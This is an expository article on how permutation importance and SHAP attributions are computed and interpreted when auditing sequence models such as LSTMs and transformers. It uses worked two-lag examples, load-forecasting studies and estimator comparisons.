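# Reliability of permutation importance and SHAP for auditing what sequence models have learned

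## What an audit of a sequence model tries to find out

A sequence model is a machine-learning model whose inputs come in an order, such as the hourly readings of an electricity meter or the words of a sentence. It uses the inputs so far to compute an output, often a forecast of the next item. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the rule for computing that output by adjusting the model's numerical parameters, sometimes many billions of them, until the outputs fit a set of past examples. People learn very little from looking at the fitted parameters, so developers, regulators and buyers test the model from outside to find out which past values, events or words the output depends on. These audits commonly use two scores. Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when the auditor shuffles the values of one input across examples. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses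 a rule from game theory to divide a single prediction among the inputs. Both methods give each input a number, called an attribution, and whether that number is right depends on what the auditor wanted to know.

### Models that take their inputs in order

The simplest way to forecast a series is to give a model a window of the series' past values. Each of these inputs, taken some number of steps before the moment being predicted, is called a lag. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) forecast electrical load on a German grid. Their models take the 168 hourly loads of one week, along with calendar and weather data, and predict the 168 hourly loads of the following week.

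A recurrent network processes such a window one step at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and at step t computes a new state from the old one and the current input: h(t) = g(h(t−1), x(t)), with the same fitted function g at every step. The output depends only on the hidden state, so an old value can affect a forecast only through the states computed after it, and each update may erase some of its effect. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network designed to reduce this loss. It has a second list of numbers, the cell state, and computes gates (numbers between 0 and 1) that control how much of the cell state is kept at each step, how much new information is added to it and how much of it reaches the hidden state.

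A transformer takes in the whole window at once, without such a chain, and combines positions through a mechanism called attention. In the notation of Hertel and colleagues, the model computes a query vector q for the current position, and a key vector k(i) and a value vector u(i) for every position i in the context. It scores each position by dividing the dot product of q and k(i) by the square root of the vectors' dimension. It then normalises the scores into weights that add up to 1, multiplies each value vector by its weight, and sums the results. A large language model is a very big transformer that has learned from text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Some people treat the attention weights themselves as the answer to an audit, though the practice is controversial.

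After training, each of these models is a fixed function f from inputs to output, which matters more for an audit than their differences in architecture. A learned dependency is a way the output changes when one of the inputs changes. Suppose an auditor changes the Tuesday noon load in an LSTM's input and leaves the other 167 hours unchanged. Every hidden state from Tuesday noon onwards changes, and the auditor observes the total effect on the forecast.

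### Use, information and cause

The question "Which inputs matter?" is too vague to answer. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare an explanation of a model to a statistic such as the mean, which summarises a large object in a few numbers and is useful only if people know which question they can answer with it. They argue that attribution methods do badly by this standard. The methods are all meant to show which inputs are important, but their results differ so much that they cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance. For sequence models, it helps to distinguish three ideas of importance.

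One question in an audit is which inputs the fitted function f uses. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make questions like this precise by defining when an input is irrelevant. An input is functionally irrelevant if some function of the other inputs alone gives the same output as f everywhere in the input space. This definition doesn't refer to data, so f still uses an input even if changing it would affect the output only for combinations of inputs that never occur in practice.

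Another aim is to find out which inputs carry the information behind the model's accuracy. This depends on the data, and the question has two versions. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers have any association with the disease, or whether a particular one is needed given all the rest. A noisy copy of a perfect predictor is highly informative by itself but adds no information when the original is available. Raskutti and colleagues measure the added value of an input as the lowest risk (expected loss) that a class of models can reach without the input, minus the lowest it can reach with it. That quantity depends on the data, the loss and the class of models, and the model being audited need not come near it. Scores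 computed from a fitted model's loss have a narrower meaning. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such scores, cautions that they measure predictive reliance under one particular way of removing an input, such as shuffling or refitting, and are not general measures of statistical dependence.

The third idea is cause. An input is causally relevant if intervening on the thing it records would change the outcome in the world. An input can be informative without being causally relevant. For example, a barometer helps to forecast a storm, but holding its needle in place would not prevent the storm. A causally relevant input can also add no information to what the other inputs already provide. Raskutti and colleagues give a chain in which X determines M and M determines Y. Changing X changes Y, but X does not help anyone who already knows M to forecast Y.

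Whether a model uses a feature and whether that feature causes the outcome in the world are easy to confuse, because auditors speak of intervening in both cases. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the two questions by distinguishing the true feature of an object in the world from the number entered into the algorithm. The number causes the output because the program computes the output from it, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. An auditor can overwrite a patient's blood pressure in the input file and see how the predicted risk changes, but this does not show what would happen to the patient if a drug lowered the blood pressure.

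### True to the model or true to the data

These distinctions were central to a dispute about SHAP, which needs a rule for estimating what the model would output if some inputs were unknown. The missing values can be drawn either without regard to the known inputs or from values that are likely given those inputs. Janzing and colleagues argued that the first option is right in principle. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that the choice depends on the application. Attributions that are true to the model credit only the inputs it uses, while those that are true to the data follow correlations in the data and spread credit over inputs that are informative about the outcome, even if the model ignores some of them.

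Chen and colleagues argue from two cases. In the first, a bank has turned down a loan applicant, who wants to know what to change. The explanation has to describe the bank's own model, because crediting an input the model ignores would lead the applicant to change something that has no effect on the decision. In the second, a biologist with gene-expression data from leukaemia patients is looking for the genes that determine the response to a drug. The biologist is not interested in the particular model, since many others might represent the same process equally well. If the model uses only one gene from a correlated group, an explanation of that model would give the other genes no credit. Chen and colleagues think most uses of explanation methods resemble the applicant's.

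An explanation that is true to the model shows which inputs the model uses. One that is true to the data comes closest to showing which inputs carry information about the outcome. The biologist in the example wants to find causes, which correlations alone cannot identify, but spreading credit over a group of correlated inputs can give her more candidates to test in the laboratory. Raskutti and colleagues state conditions under which an association is enough to establish whether an input is a cause. The main one is randomisation, meaning that something like a coin toss set the input's value. Historical data from a power grid rarely meet this condition.

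A developer looking for a spurious cue asks about use, as does a regulator who wants to know whether a credit model uses postcodes. An engineer who wants to remove an expensive sensor asks about information. A physiologist who trains a network on heart recordings to learn about hearts is probably asking about causes. Fairness auditors are harder to place because fairness has several definitions. Demographic parity, as Raskutti and colleagues note, requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex, while counterfactual fairness requires them to stay the same under an intervention on that attribute. A model that never receives the attribute can still violate parity through inputs correlated with it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies the model/data distinction to fairness and compares both kinds of SHAP value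 on four prediction tasks from US census data.

### Two lags and a model that ignores one

A small example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose a series has mean 0 and variance 1, and a model takes two lagged values as inputs, the older value a and the more recent value b. The correlation between a and b is 0.9. Model A ignores a and uses b as its prediction, so f(a, b) = b. What score should a get?

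If the auditor asks how much Model A uses a, the answer is 0. If the auditor asks how much information a carries, a by itself is a good stand-in for b: the best straight-line guess of b is 0.9a, which accounts for 0.9² = 81 per cent of the variance in b and hence in Model A's output. Whether a would add anything to b depends on the series. If the next value depends on the past only through b, a adds nothing; otherwise, Model A misses some useful information. Whether a has a causal effect depends on what the series measures. If it measures daily water levels in a reservoir, draining the reservoir two days ago would have lowered both yesterday's level and today's, so a deserves credit even though the model does not use it. If the values are thermometer readings, warming the bulb two days ago would have changed only a.

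A score of zero for a and a score well above zero can thus both be correct, for different auditors. An almost identical pair of lags appears in *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint in which the older lag should score zero when the model uses only the recent one, and nonzero when the model uses both. These requirements are uncontroversial. In a further case, there is no noise, so the recent lag is always an exact multiple of the older one, and the model has an added term that multiplies the gap between the recent lag and that multiple. The gap is zero on every example that can occur, so the term is too. According to the preprint, the older lag should still score zero, because two models with the same outputs on all possible data should receive the same scores. By the functional definition of Raskutti and colleagues,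 the older lag is relevant because changing it alone changes the output. An auditor who worries about a broken sensor has good reason to prefer the functional definition, since a broken sensor would produce combinations of values that never occurred before.

### Why the inputs of a sequence are nearly always correlated

If a and b were independent, much of this disagreement would disappear, but values in a sequence rarely are. Autocorrelation, the correlation between values of the same series at different times, is usually what makes forecasting from lags possible. In a series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, neighbouring values have the same correlation everywhere. So if a and b are one step apart, their correlation of 0.9 is also the correlation between b and the value to be predicted. Removing it would leave little that could be forecast from the lags.

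Inputs from outside the series also depend on one another. Temperature varies with the season, and each hour follows the one before. Hertel and colleagues point out that drawing such inputs independently can produce a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon, or 30 degrees in winter. Words constrain one another at least as tightly, although they have no correlation coefficient. The word after "Kuala" is almost certainly "Lumpur", and the grammar and topic of a sentence rule out most words at most positions.

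Correlation also makes it hard to tell models apart by their predictions. If another network trained on the same series had learned to output the average of a and b, its outputs would have a correlation of about 0.97 with those of Model A. On a noisy target the two might be equally accurate, although only one of them uses the older lag. A large part of an audit's purpose is to distinguish such models. Most of the theory about scores under correlation, however, concerns the columns of a table, and it is not obvious that the results carry over to sequences. Lags have an order in time, which restricts what can have caused what. A language model's training text probably includes many broken sentences, whereas a load forecaster's training data never include a Monday that turns into a Friday.

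### How to tell whether a score is right

For a function as simple as Model A, one can derive the score by hand and compare it with the correct answer to the chosen question. A single counterexample refutes a general claim about a method, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

In a simulation, the experimenter generates a series in which a known lag causes the target, trains a network on it and checks whether the score picks out that lag. But the network may have failed to learn that lag, or may have learned a correlated neighbour instead, so a score that looks wrong could accurately describe a badly trained model. Raskutti and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the function that generated their data instead of a model fitted to it, but this leaves out the fitted network, which is what an auditor has to examine. Even a known data source does not determine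 the correct explanation by itself. Hertel and colleagues obtained the reference explanations for their synthetic load data by applying SHAP to the generating process, and they concede that other explanations might be valid under other assumptions, especially for a model that had learned different dependencies.

On real data, nobody knows which inputs the model relies on, so auditors compare the scores with domain knowledge, such as the expectation that holidays lower the load and rain matters little. Agreement with expectations is weak evidence, because if the model did rely on an absurd cue, the correct score would look wrong. A better check is to change an input that the score marks as irrelevant, hold the rest of the window fixed, and see whether the forecast changes. With a language model, the auditor can delete or replace a word. Such edits test whether the model uses an input, but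 when inputs are correlated, they easily produce an off-distribution input, a combination that rarely occurs in the training data.

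## How permutation importance is computed

Permutation importance requires only the fitted model's outputs, examples with known targets and a loss function, so the procedure is the same for a linear regression, an LSTM or a transformer.

### Shuffling one input

The auditor starts with a fitted model f and n examples, usually ones that played no part in the fitting. Running f on them and averaging the loss L gives the original error. The auditor then shuffles the column of data that holds input j. Each example keeps its target and all its other inputs but gets its value of j from a randomly chosen example. Running the same f on the altered data gives a new average loss, and the score is the rise. Since a single shuffle can be unrepresentative, the auditor does this K times and averages:

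I(j) = (1/K) Σₖ (1/n) Σᵢ L(y(i), f(x(i) with entry j from example πₖ(i))) − (1/n) Σᵢ L(y(i), f(x(i)))

Here πₖ is the k-th random reordering of the examples. The method does not retrain the model, so the score takes little compute and describes only this model. The scikit-learn documentation page *Permutation feature importance* warns that an input with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

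The scores can add up to more than the model's accuracy, so they can't be read as shares of it. In an example on the same page, a linear model of diabetes data has an R² (the share of the target's variance that it explains) of 0.356 on held-out patients. Shuffling the four highest-scoring inputs, one at a time, lowers R² by 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056, a total of 0.524. This is possible because shuffling supplies wrong values for an input, which can be worse than supplying none. Scikit-learn cautions that the ranking of inputs can also depend on the measure of error, particularly when one of the classes to be predicted is rare, although in this example two other measures give the same ranking.

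### From random forests to any model

Breiman introduced the method in *Random Forests* (2001). A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, each fitted to a random sample of the examples. The examples left out of a tree's sample, called out-of-bag examples, serve as its held-out data. Breiman shuffled one variable in each tree's out-of-bag examples, combined the trees' votes and reported the percentage rise in misclassifications. In one test, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest that used only that issue was wrong 4.3 per cent of the time, about as often as one that used all 16.

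Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, defined reliance on an input in a way that applies to any model. Let e_orig be the ordinary expected loss, and let e_switch be the expected loss when the input of interest comes from one example and everything else comes from another, drawn independently. The model's reliance on the input is the ratio e_switch/e_orig, or alternatively the difference. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the loss. To estimate e_switch, they average over all n(n−1) pairs of different examples, whereas Breiman used a single random shuffle. For large datasets, they suggest splitting the data in half and exchanging the input's values between the halves.

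Fisher and colleagues were mainly concerned that equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, so they also compute the lowest and highest reliance on an input among all models of a given class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. An auditor of one deployed network needs that network's own score rather than the range, and computing the range for neural networks was an open problem when they wrote.

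Auditors disagree about whether to use training or held-out data. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can give a good estimate if the sample is large enough and the class of models simple enough, which is hard to guarantee for a large network. Held-out data show which inputs help the model on new cases. If an input scores high on the training data and low on held-out data, the model may have overfitted to it. With sequences, the held-out data should come from a separate period. Two week-long windows that start an hour apart share 167 of their 168 hourly values, so a random split would put nearly identical windows in the training and held-out sets.

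### The scores for Model A

Model A from the previous section takes two lags with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, ignores the older value a, and outputs the recent value b. If the target is b plus noise that neither lag can predict, with variance s², the model's mean squared error is s². Shuffling a doesn't change the outputs, so its score is 0 in every repeat. Shuffling b replaces it with an independent value b′. The error becomes the variance of b − b′ plus the noise variance, or 2 + s², so the score of b is 2. Replacing b with its mean of 0 would raise the error by only 1.

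The score of 2 for b depends on the assumed target. In a stationary series, where the target also has variance 1 and its correlation with b is 0.9, the error rises from 0.2 to 2, so b scores 1.8. The score of a is still 0.

There is a general result for linear models fitted by least squares, which Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, state as a theorem. Per example, the expected score is

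I(j) = 2 β(j)² Var(x(j)),

where β(j) is the fitted coefficient of input j. Shuffling changes the output by β(j) times the difference between two independent draws of x(j), and that difference has variance 2 Var(x(j)). The model's original errors add nothing further, because least squares leaves them uncorrelated with every input. Correlations among the inputs do not appear in the formula, although they can affect which coefficients the fitting procedure finds.

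### What to shuffle in a sequence

In a table, the natural unit to shuffle is a column. A sequence offers several choices, and each one breaks different correlations.

| What the auditor shuffles | Question | Correlations kept | Correlations broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lag, across examples | Does accuracy depend on this position when all other values stay in place? | Those among the other inputs | Between this lag and its neighbours, other variables and the target |
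| One variable's whole history, from another example | Does accuracy depend on this variable at all? | Autocorrelation within the variable | Between the variable and other variables or the target |
| A window of one variable, from the same steps of another example | Does accuracy depend on this stretch of time? | Those within the window | Across the window's edges, and with other variables and the target |
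| The order of steps within a window of the same example | Does accuracy depend on order, or only on which values occur? | None that depend on order, but the window's mean and maximum survive | Autocorrelation within the window, and step-by-step links to other variables |

Scores from different rows are not comparable. Exchanging a and b within every example makes Model A output a, which raises its error by 0.2, the variance of b − a. Shuffling b across examples raises it by 2. Model A depends entirely on which value comes last, but neighbouring values are so similar that swapping them adds little error. A low score for order is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores order when the series is smooth.

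Auditors can also shuffle many inputs together. In *Transformers vs. Recurrent Models for Estimating Forest Gross Primary Production*, Montero, Mahecha and colleagues (2025) used an LSTM and a transformer to estimate the daily carbon uptake of 19 European forests, giving each model 120 days of satellite and sunlight data. To find out how far back the models relied on the data, they shuffled all but the most recent days across examples, then repeated this with fewer and fewer days left intact. Both models' errors stayed stable until few intact days remained, then rose more sharply for the LSTM.

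During periods of unusually low uptake, however, shuffling made the LSTM more accurate. Its median normalised error fell from 0.370 with the whole window intact to 0.289 when all but about the last four days were shuffled. Montero and colleagues conclude that the LSTM needs little history. But the older days must have been affecting its output and making it less accurate, since shuffling them reduced the error. Permutation importance measures a rise in error, so an input gets a negative score if using it makes the model less accurate, and a score of about zero if it helps as often as it hurts.

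Data with more than one kind of structure can be shuffled in steps. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) uses two, first along time and then, at each time, across weather stations and parallel forecast runs together.

### TIME: finding the window and testing the order

Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, combined the last three shuffles in the table into a procedure called TIME (Temporal Importance Model Explanation). The auditor first swaps each variable's whole history with that of other examples. If a variable's score is statistically significant, the auditor then searches for the window of time responsible, assuming there is only one. The search finds the longest stretch at the start of the sequence and the longest stretch at the end that each score less than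 (1 − γ)/2 of the variable's total, where the auditor chooses γ. With γ = 0.95, the limit is 2.5 per cent for each stretch. The search for the early stretch begins with the first half of the sequence, shortens it if the score is too high and lengthens it if the score is low enough. The steps between the early and late stretches form the important window, and the auditor finally shuffles them to test whether their order matters.

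To test significance, TIME counts how many of K shuffles produce a loss no higher than the original and computes p = (count + 1)/(K + 1). A correction for multiple testing is meant to keep false findings to 10 per cent of all findings on average.

Sood and Craven tested TIME on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 examples of ten variables over 20 time steps. Five variables determined the target, each through one randomly placed window of time steps. They built the models without training, by adding small contributions from the other five variables to the true function until a classifier was 90 per cent accurate. On these classifiers, TIME found 93.0 per cent of the relevant variables, and 3.7 per cent of its findings were false. Shuffling each time step separately found 83.6 per cent, with 16.4 per cent of findings false. SAGE, a method based on Shapley values, found 80.6 per cent, with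 19.4 per cent false.

The comparison favours TIME in one respect, since every relevant variable had a single unbroken window, as TIME assumes. The models used the five "irrelevant" variables, since changing them changed the output, but the test counted reporting them as an error because they did not help predict the target. The test therefore measures how well TIME finds inputs that support accuracy, and a regulator looking for any use of a forbidden input would need a different test.

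Sood and Craven also applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital from the first 48 hours of their records. TIME marked 31 of 76 variables as important, mostly in the later hours. They then retrained the network on only those variables and time windows. The retrained network's AUC (the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived) was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for networks given 31 variables and windows at random. This shows that the selected inputs carry nearly all the useful information, but the original network may still have used the others, because retraining can make up for the loss of an input that duplicated another.

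TIME requires sequences of equal length with regular time steps, and it breaks correlations between variables. Sood and Craven (2022) add in the published version that scores are not additive in general, so the important window may not account for the share γ of the variable's total score. *OrdShap* (2025) uses Shapley values to separate the effect of an input's value from that of its position by moving the input around the sequence.

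### How redundant lags hide one another

When several inputs carry the same information, shuffling one of them leaves the others in place. For a model that adds up separate contributions, with squared error and variables independent of one another, Sood and Craven derive the expected score of a window W as

I(W) = 2 [cov(y, g(W)) − cov(g(W), g(rest))],

where g(W) is what the window contributes to the output and g(rest) is what the variable's other steps contribute. The subtracted term is the overlap between the two. Consider the network from the previous section that outputs the average of a and b, with b plus noise as the target. Shuffling a raises the error by 2 × (0.45 − 0.225) = 0.45, and shuffling b raises it by 0.55. Shuffling them together, as one block, raises it by 1.9, nearly twice the sum.

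If a and b are exact copies and an accurate model has no other inputs, they cannot both score near zero. When shuffling makes the copies disagree, no output can be close to both, and the two scores must add up to at least 1. Both scores can approach zero only if the model can use another source of the same information. With a third copy c, for instance, a model could output the median of the three. Shuffling any one copy leaves two that agree, so the median doesn't change and all three score exactly 0, while shuffling them together raises the error by 2. A model that averages k identical lags gives each a score of 2/k², or 0.02 for ten lags.

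This is likely to be common in sequences, where several nearby lags often have almost the same value. Shuffling whole windows greatly reduces the problem. For the average of ten identical lags, TIME with γ = 0.95 would miss only one lag at each end, because one lag scores 1 per cent of the total and two together score 4 per cent. But if two variables are near-duplicates, such as readings from neighbouring thermometers, each can still mask the other's importance unless the auditor shuffles them as a group.

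scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest that classifies breast tumours with 97 per cent accuracy on test data. Yet shuffling any single input in the training data lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. The example then groups the correlated inputs, keeps one from each group and fits a new forest, which is also 97 per cent accurate. The new forest's importance scores are easier to interpret, but they don't describe the forest being audited.

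Breiman noted that two identical variables can both have high importance scores, even though either would be enough alone, because a random forest picks them about equally often. In his diabetes data, adding the variable with the second-highest score to the one with the highest lowered the error only from 29.7 to 29.4 per cent.

### What shuffling assumes

A permutation score is an average over input combinations created by shuffling, so it is meaningful only if the model's behaviour on those combinations is informative. Strong correlation between features makes many of the combinations off-distribution. For example, if features a and b are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, they differ by more than 1.34 in about one real example in 370, but in about a third of examples after one of them is shuffled.

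Hooker and colleagues give the example of a medical model with sex and pregnancy as inputs, where shuffling would test predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so these predictions depend on how the learning method extrapolates. A linear model extrapolates with the same coefficients everywhere, so its scores follow the simple formula above. The scores of random forests and neural networks need not follow it, and in a ten-feature simulation Hooker and colleagues found that these scores exaggerated the importance of correlated inputs. They recommend alternatives such as conditional permutation, which draws each replacement from values that are likely given the other inputs.

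Hooker and colleagues used the scores to estimate the relationship behind the data, which they distinguish from auditing a fixed model. In an audit, any change in output under shuffling still proves that the model uses the input. The size of the score is harder to interpret, because a large score may come mostly from combinations of input values that the model will never receive in use.

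## How SHAP values, summary plots and dependence plots are computed

Unlike permutation importance, SHAP works on one prediction at a time and does not need the true target values. It takes the difference between that prediction and the model's average output and divides it among the inputs, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game.

### Sharing a payoff among players

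A cooperative game has a set of players and a function v that gives the payoff v(S) of every group S of players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and used a small cooperative game to test people's intuitions. Three men, here called Al, Ben and Carl, take a quiz, and the group earns $1 for each question its best member gets right. Al gets 5 questions right, Ben 4 and Carl none, so together they earn $5.

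Shapley's rule lets the players join one at a time, credits each with the rise in the payoff when he joins, and averages over all orders. Al adds $5 if he joins before Ben and $1 if he joins after him. Each happens in half of the six orders, so Al gets $3. Ben adds $4 before Al and nothing after him, which gives him $2, and Carl gets nothing. For d players, the share of player i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

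where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty group. Symmetry requires two players who would add the same amount to every group to get equal shares. The dummy axiom gives a share of zero to any player who adds nothing to any group. Additivity requires that when the payoffs of two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games.

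*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses an example to show why it matters to average over the orders in which features are considered. A decision tree outputs a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. A second tree gives the same outputs, plus 10 for any patient with a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. An older method follows a patient with both symptoms down each tree and credits each symptom with the change in expected risk at its split. The first tree splits on fever first, so the expected risk goes from 20 to 40 to 80, and cough gets 40. The second tree splits on cough first, so the expected risk goes from 25 to 50 to 90, and cough gets only 25, even though this tree depends more on cough. Shapley's rule averages over both orders and gives cough 30 in the first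 tree and 35 in the second.

### What a model outputs when some inputs are unknown

A forecaster fitted to 168 hourly loads can't run with 60 of them blank, so SHAP needs a value function, a rule for what the model would output if only a subset S of the inputs were known. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compare the common choices in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. All of these choices keep the known inputs at their values in the example being explained.

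| Version | v(S) | What replaces an unknown lag |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model's output with a fixed stand-in for every unknown input | A constant, such as zero or the mean |
| Marginal | The average output over many background examples | Its value in a background window, whatever the known lags are |
| Conditional | The expected output given the known inputs | Values that are likely given the known lags |

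The baseline version takes one run of the model per group S, but the choice of baseline can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and sex, with a baseline of all zeros. A man's sex gets a SHAP value of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the coefficients are changed to keep every prediction the same. An input whose value equals its baseline also always gets zero, since replacing it changes nothing. With the mean as the baseline, an hour of average load gets no credit, even if the model depends heavily on that hour.

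Marginal SHAP values equal the average of the baseline SHAP values over all the background examples, so they don't depend on a single arbitrary stand-in. The method fills in all the unknown lags from one background window at a time, so these lags are consistent with one another but may not be consistent with the known lags.

Conditional SHAP requires a distribution that the auditor usually doesn't have. The auditor could average the outputs for past examples that match the known inputs, but exact matches are rare. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall. With dozens of known hourly loads, there would be no match. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also finds conditional SHAP highly sensitive to sparse data. Auditors can instead assume a normal distribution, train a generative model to fill in the unknown inputs,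 or train a surrogate model to reproduce the original's outputs when some inputs are hidden. A developer can also build the forecaster to handle missing inputs, as Hertel and colleagues did with a transformer that excludes them from its attention.

SHAP values in a report can be either conditional or marginal, because the name covers both. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, but to compute them they assumed that the inputs were independent, which turns the conditional version into the marginal one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. But in the paper describing *shapr*, their own package for conditional SHAP, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) say that almost all other packages compute only marginal values.

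The axioms don't determine which of the three versions to use either, because all three satisfy them. The dummy axiom applies only to inputs that never change v, and an input that the model ignores can still change v if v depends on correlations in the data.

### Marginal SHAP for Model A

Model A, as before, outputs the recent lag b and ignores the older lag a. Both lags have mean 0. Suppose a = b = 1. Two inputs give four groups to evaluate.

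| Known inputs | What Model A receives | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | a and b from the background data | 0 |
| a | a = 1, b from the background data | 0 |
| b | a from the background data, b = 1 | 1 |
| a and b | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 |

If a joins first, it raises v from 0 to 0, and b then raises it from 0 to 1. If b joins first, it raises v from 0 to 1, and a adds nothing. So a gets 0 and b gets 1 in both orders, and their sum is the prediction minus the average output. The correlation between the lags plays no part in the calculation. (Conditional SHAP would give a some credit, because knowing a changes the expected value of b.)

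For any linear model, marginal SHAP has a simple formula:

φ(i) = β(i) × (x(i) − mean of x(i)),

where β(i) is the coefficient of input i and the mean is taken over the background data. The network that outputs the average of a and b gives each lag 0.5 at this point.

The formula also shows how much a SHAP value depends on the background data. If the auditor draws the background only from weeks in which b averages 1, Model A's prediction of 1 equals the background average, so b gets 0. Comparing a January week with all weeks answers a different question from comparing it with other January weeks, and the auditor may want either answer. Even with the full background, b gets 0 whenever its value is 0, though Model A uses nothing else, so a SHAP value of 0 on one example is no evidence that the model ignores an input.

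### How the estimators work

The number of groups doubles with each added input. Two lags form 4 groups, but a week of hourly loads forms 2¹⁶⁸, or about 4 × 10⁵⁰, so auditors have to sample the groups or use the model's structure.

| Estimator | Models | Value function | Source of estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any | Usually marginal | Random choice of groups |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Decision trees and forests | Marginal | None for the given background data |
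| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Decision trees and forests | A rough version of conditional | Uses the tree's branches in place of the data distribution |
| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | Marginal | Approximation at each layer |
| GradientSHAP | Models with gradients | Close to marginal, but blends inputs in gradually | Random sampling, plus the effect of blending |

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. The auditor samples groups of inputs and computes v(S) for each one. Every group becomes a row of data with a 1 for each known input and a 0 for each unknown one. A weighted linear regression then predicts v(S) from the ones and zeros, and its coefficients are the SHAP values. The weight of a group is

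(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. With four inputs, a group of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and a group of two has 1/8. The empty and full groups have infinite weight, which forces the SHAP values to add up correctly. Small and large groups weigh more because they come closest to isolating a single input. Nothing in the regression requires the marginal value function, and Jullum and colleagues use the same regression with conditional values of v(S).

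Sampling can require many model runs, up to 200,000 for one explanation with 2,000 groups and 100 background windows. Pairing each sampled group with the group of all the other inputs helps. When Chen, Covert and colleagues compared sampling methods on three models, the paired form of KernelSHAP converged fastest with 10 and 79 inputs. With 280 inputs, methods that draw more samples for the inputs with the most variable contributions did better. That may matter for long windows, where many lags contribute almost nothing.

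TreeSHAP is much faster, but it works only on decision trees and collections of them. It follows all the groups of inputs down the branches at once, keeping track of their sizes. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. The interventional variant computes exact marginal SHAP for the chosen background data. The path-dependent variant needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an unknown input, it takes both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. This is meant to approximate conditional SHAP, but the tree may not contain the necessary correlations. For example, if a tree splits only on input b, this variant gives input a zero credit, however strongly the two are correlated.

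DeepSHAP runs a neural network on the example and on a reference input, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's difference among the units that feed it and combining these shares by a chain rule until it reaches the inputs. It averages the results over many references from the background data. The shares are exact for linear layers, maximum functions and activation functions with one input, but combining them across layers is an approximation. An LSTM also multiplies gates by states, which is not one of those operations.

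The error occurs even in a very small network. Suppose a unit outputs the sum of two inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs are 2 and −1, and the reference value for each is 0. The unit outputs 2 with only the first input present, 0 with only the second, and 1 with both. The exact Shapley values are therefore 1.5 and −0.5, but the chain rule gives 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

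GradientSHAP averages the network's gradient at random points on the straight line between a background example and the example being explained, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which Chen, Covert and colleagues relate to a version of the Shapley value for games with infinitely many players. Along this line, all inputs move towards their actual values together, instead of switching from unknown to known one by one. On the two-input unit, GradientSHAP also gives 2 and −1. These are the exact values of the quantity it estimates, so more samples would not bring them closer to 1.5 and −0.5. Words have no gradient, so with a language model the method has to work on the lists of numbers that represent them.

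### Estimation error and the choice of value function

Two analysts may get different SHAP values for the same lag because they used different value functions or because one of them used too few samples. More samples would solve only the second problem. If an analyst repeats KernelSHAP with new random groups and the SHAP values change noticeably, the estimate has not converged. If each analyst's values are stable but the two sets still differ, the analysts probably used different value functions, background data or approximation methods.

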